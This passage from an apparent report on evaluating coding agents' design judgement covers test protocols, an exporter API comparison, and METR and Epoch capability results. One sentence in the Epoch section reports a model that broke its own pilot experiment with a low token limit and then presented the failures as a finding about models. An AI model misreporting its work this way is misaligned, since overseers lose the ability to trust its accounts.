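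For architecture, *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) had agents change code in two different architectures under four sets of instructions, and compared the results on eleven measures of structure. How much the instructions mattered depended on the architecture. They made little difference to one of the two, but an AI reviewer that considered which parts of the code belonged together altered both. A test with a single starting architecture could therefore make training look much more or much less effective than it is. CodeThread's 70 refactoring tasks, described earlier, can test whether agents are able to reorganise code when asked, but not whether they notice that their code needs reorganising.

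### A test protocol

These benchmarks compare finished models. To find out what training changed, trainers could proceed like this:

1. Before training, sort the design problems by the decision they depend on, and hold out whole groups. The model might train on tasks that add output formats or switch data sources, and never see one about permissions, undoing an action or running jobs in parallel. Task labels such as "new feature" are too vague for this, so somebody has to read the reference solutions.
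2. Hold out repositories separately. Then test familiar problems in new repositories and new problems in familiar ones.
3. Test three versions of the model with the same prompts. One has had no further RL, one has trained on the same tasks with a reward for passing tests, and one has trained with the design reward.
4. Repeat the tests at several program sizes and sequence lengths, from more than one starting architecture and in at least two agent frameworks. Fable 5.1's libraries scored 47.5 in one framework and 39.9 in another.
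5. Have a held-out agent make later changes to the resulting code, and compare success and cost.

If the model improves on familiar problems in new repositories but not on new problems in familiar repositories, it has learned a set of solutions rather than how to judge a design. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary RL can make an agent more thorough everywhere, so without the version trained only on passing tests, trainers could mistake thoroughness for design skill.

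Testing API design needs an extra step, in which new users write programs against the interface. They should get the documentation and a working copy of the library, but not its source code. In LibraryDesignBench, the user agents can read the library's files, so they can make up for a confusing interface by studying the code behind it. Most of the users can be agents, but a smaller group of human programmers should write some of the same programs, to check whether people and agents have trouble with the same interfaces.

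The testers then count errors, workarounds and breaking changes. An error is a program that uses the interface wrongly and fails. A workaround is code that rebuilds something the library should have offered, or that it offers in a form that is hard to use. To count breaking changes, the testers have another agent extend the library and rerun all the old programs unedited.

The user agents' instructions and effort level need to stay fixed, because changing either could easily hide the effect of the design. When Luna was given few instructions about using the library, it never opened the library in 24 percent of attempts. It passed 51.4 percent of the tests at low effort and 84.5 percent at high effort.

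Programs that use the same API also aren't independent, because one bad decision can cause trouble in all of them. If each API has $m$ programs and the correlation between their results is $r$, they carry as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent programs. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty programs count as about three. Testing 30 APIs with 4 programs each is then worth about 63 independent programs, while testing 6 APIs with 20 programs each is worth only about 18, for the same amount of work by the users.

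### Two versions of an exporter API

Suppose other teams want to use the exporter in their own programs. It supports CSV and HTML so far, and two models have proposed these interfaces:

```python
# Version 1
def export(report, fmt, region=None):
    """Return the report as text, or "" if there is nothing to export."""

# Version 2
def select(report, region=None):
    """Return the matching rows. Numbers stay numbers."""

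def write(rows, fmt, file):
    """Write rows to a file opened in binary mode.
    Raise NoRows if there are none."""
```

The testers ask new users for three programs. One saves the northern sales as CSV and stops with an error if there are none, one adds up the northern sales, and one puts the CSV text into an email. Another agent then extends each library with Excel files and with the German office's number format. These are the likely results:

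| Task or later change | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Save the northern sales | A program that forgets to check for `""` saves an empty file (error) | `write` stops the program |
| Add up the northern sales | The program turns CSV text back into numbers (workaround) | The program adds up the rows from `select` |
| Put the CSV text into an email | One call | The program writes to a file in memory and reads the text back (workaround) |
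| Excel arrives | `export` returns text for some formats and bytes for another, which invites errors | `fmt` gets one more possible value |
| CSV switches to decimal commas | The program that adds up sales breaks | The program that adds up sales still works |

The last row shows why the testers have to run the old programs again. Under version 1, a data row read `north,1234.5`, and the program split it at the comma. The data row now reads `north;1234,5`, so the program gets `north;1234` and `5`, and adds 5 to the total instead of 1,234.5. Nothing crashes, and a tool that only compares the two interfaces would find no breaking change because no function has changed its name or parameters.

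If most users just want text for an email, version 1 is less trouble for them than version 2. So the mix of programs in the test has to resemble real use, or the test will reward whichever interface suits the testers' examples. LibraryDesignBench took its problems from real programs in public repositories, which is a good way to get a realistic mix.

### Large systems built by agents

Agents now build systems large enough for architecture to matter. In the *js262 faceoff*, each model gets eight hours, plus an hour to wrap up, to write a JavaScript engine in C from scratch. The score is the number of cases the engine passes in the language's official test suite. A program the agent never sees runs the tests, which makes the score hard to game, but the score doesn't measure how the engine is organised.

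The finished engines would suit a design test well because they all do the same job. Researchers could give each one to a fresh copy of the same agent, ask for the same language feature or a new way of managing memory, and compare how many files the agent has to change and how much it breaks. They should choose engines with similar scores, or the comparison would again mix design with correctness.

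Of the builders' own reports, the Thoughtworks one described earlier is still the most informative about structure. Its developer had a fresh agent make the same change before and after splitting up one huge file. It would help if other builders did something similar as their systems grow, having a fresh agent make the same representative change to a new copy of the system every few weeks. If the change kept taking more work, that would be an early sign that the architecture is failing.

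### What the newest models can do

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update adds tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

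The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

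A time horizon measures whether a model can finish a task once, not whether it could then do another task of the same length that builds on the code it has just written.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is somewhat like designing software, since both require anticipating how others will use the result. But the tasks are different, and METR's results don't measure how well models design code.

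Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models and four others still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch's tasks include designing charts and planning research, so they test judgement more broadly than coding tests do, but they don't test software architecture.

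Models with greater general ability aren't always better at software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch's capabilities index but trails Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional fields but still calls it bad at software engineering. Trainers therefore shouldn't assume that a stronger model is a better designer without testing it.

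### Whether design will keep mattering

Some people expect known methods to solve the problem. The forum users mentioned earlier think that code will become clean once models have to work on their own earlier code. Cognition's developers expected their quality graders to have a much stronger effect in later models. The best evidence for this view is that models can already do better than they usually do. A prompt more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, and Opus 5.5 wrote libraries that agents used slightly more effectively than human-written ones.

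But the prompt didn't stop the decay, and the libraries mostly followed human designs. Cosine's and Cognition's results don't distinguish better design from better code in general. The prediction may well be right, but nobody has yet run an experiment that could confirm it.

Others doubt that training can teach design judgement, because good design depends on needs that nobody has stated and on results that take years to appear. Ahmad and colleagues make the first point, and expect people to keep deciding when a particular service should depart from the usual pattern. The missing parental controls are good evidence for their view. Ousterhout made the second point when he said that a manager can't measure how much faster coding will be two years later. Both points fit METR's results, since RL is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

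Trainers can plant unstated needs where an agent could discover them, and an agent can work through two years of changes in a day. But trainers can't learn in a day which changes two more years of real use will bring. Project histories help them predict those changes, but mostly for kinds of software that already exist, so judgement about new products will probably be the last part of design that training improves.

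A third view is that human standards of design will matter less once agents maintain the software. Orlanski and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view, arguing that human reviewers measure what people prefer, which may not be what agents need. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) makes a similar case about desktop software, whose menus and buttons assume that the user can see the screen. But it also argues that agents need well-designed interfaces. When functions are hard to discover, an agent has to search the documentation and experiment before it can do anything.

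A stronger version of this argument is that agents can simply rewrite code once it becomes hard to change. Rewriting is getting cheap. In MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 reproduced a 16,000-line program for $251. Thoughtworks' refactoring saved about 40 cents per change. Counting only tokens, a $251 rewrite with the same saving would pay for itself after about 630 changes, while the refactoring needed about 38. Prices will keep falling, but for refactoring as well as rewriting.

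Rewriting code also works best when its interface stays the same. An agent can replace everything inside the exporter overnight if the tests are good enough, but replacing `export` would break other teams' programs that depend on it. If code becomes disposable, quality will matter less in implementations and more in APIs.
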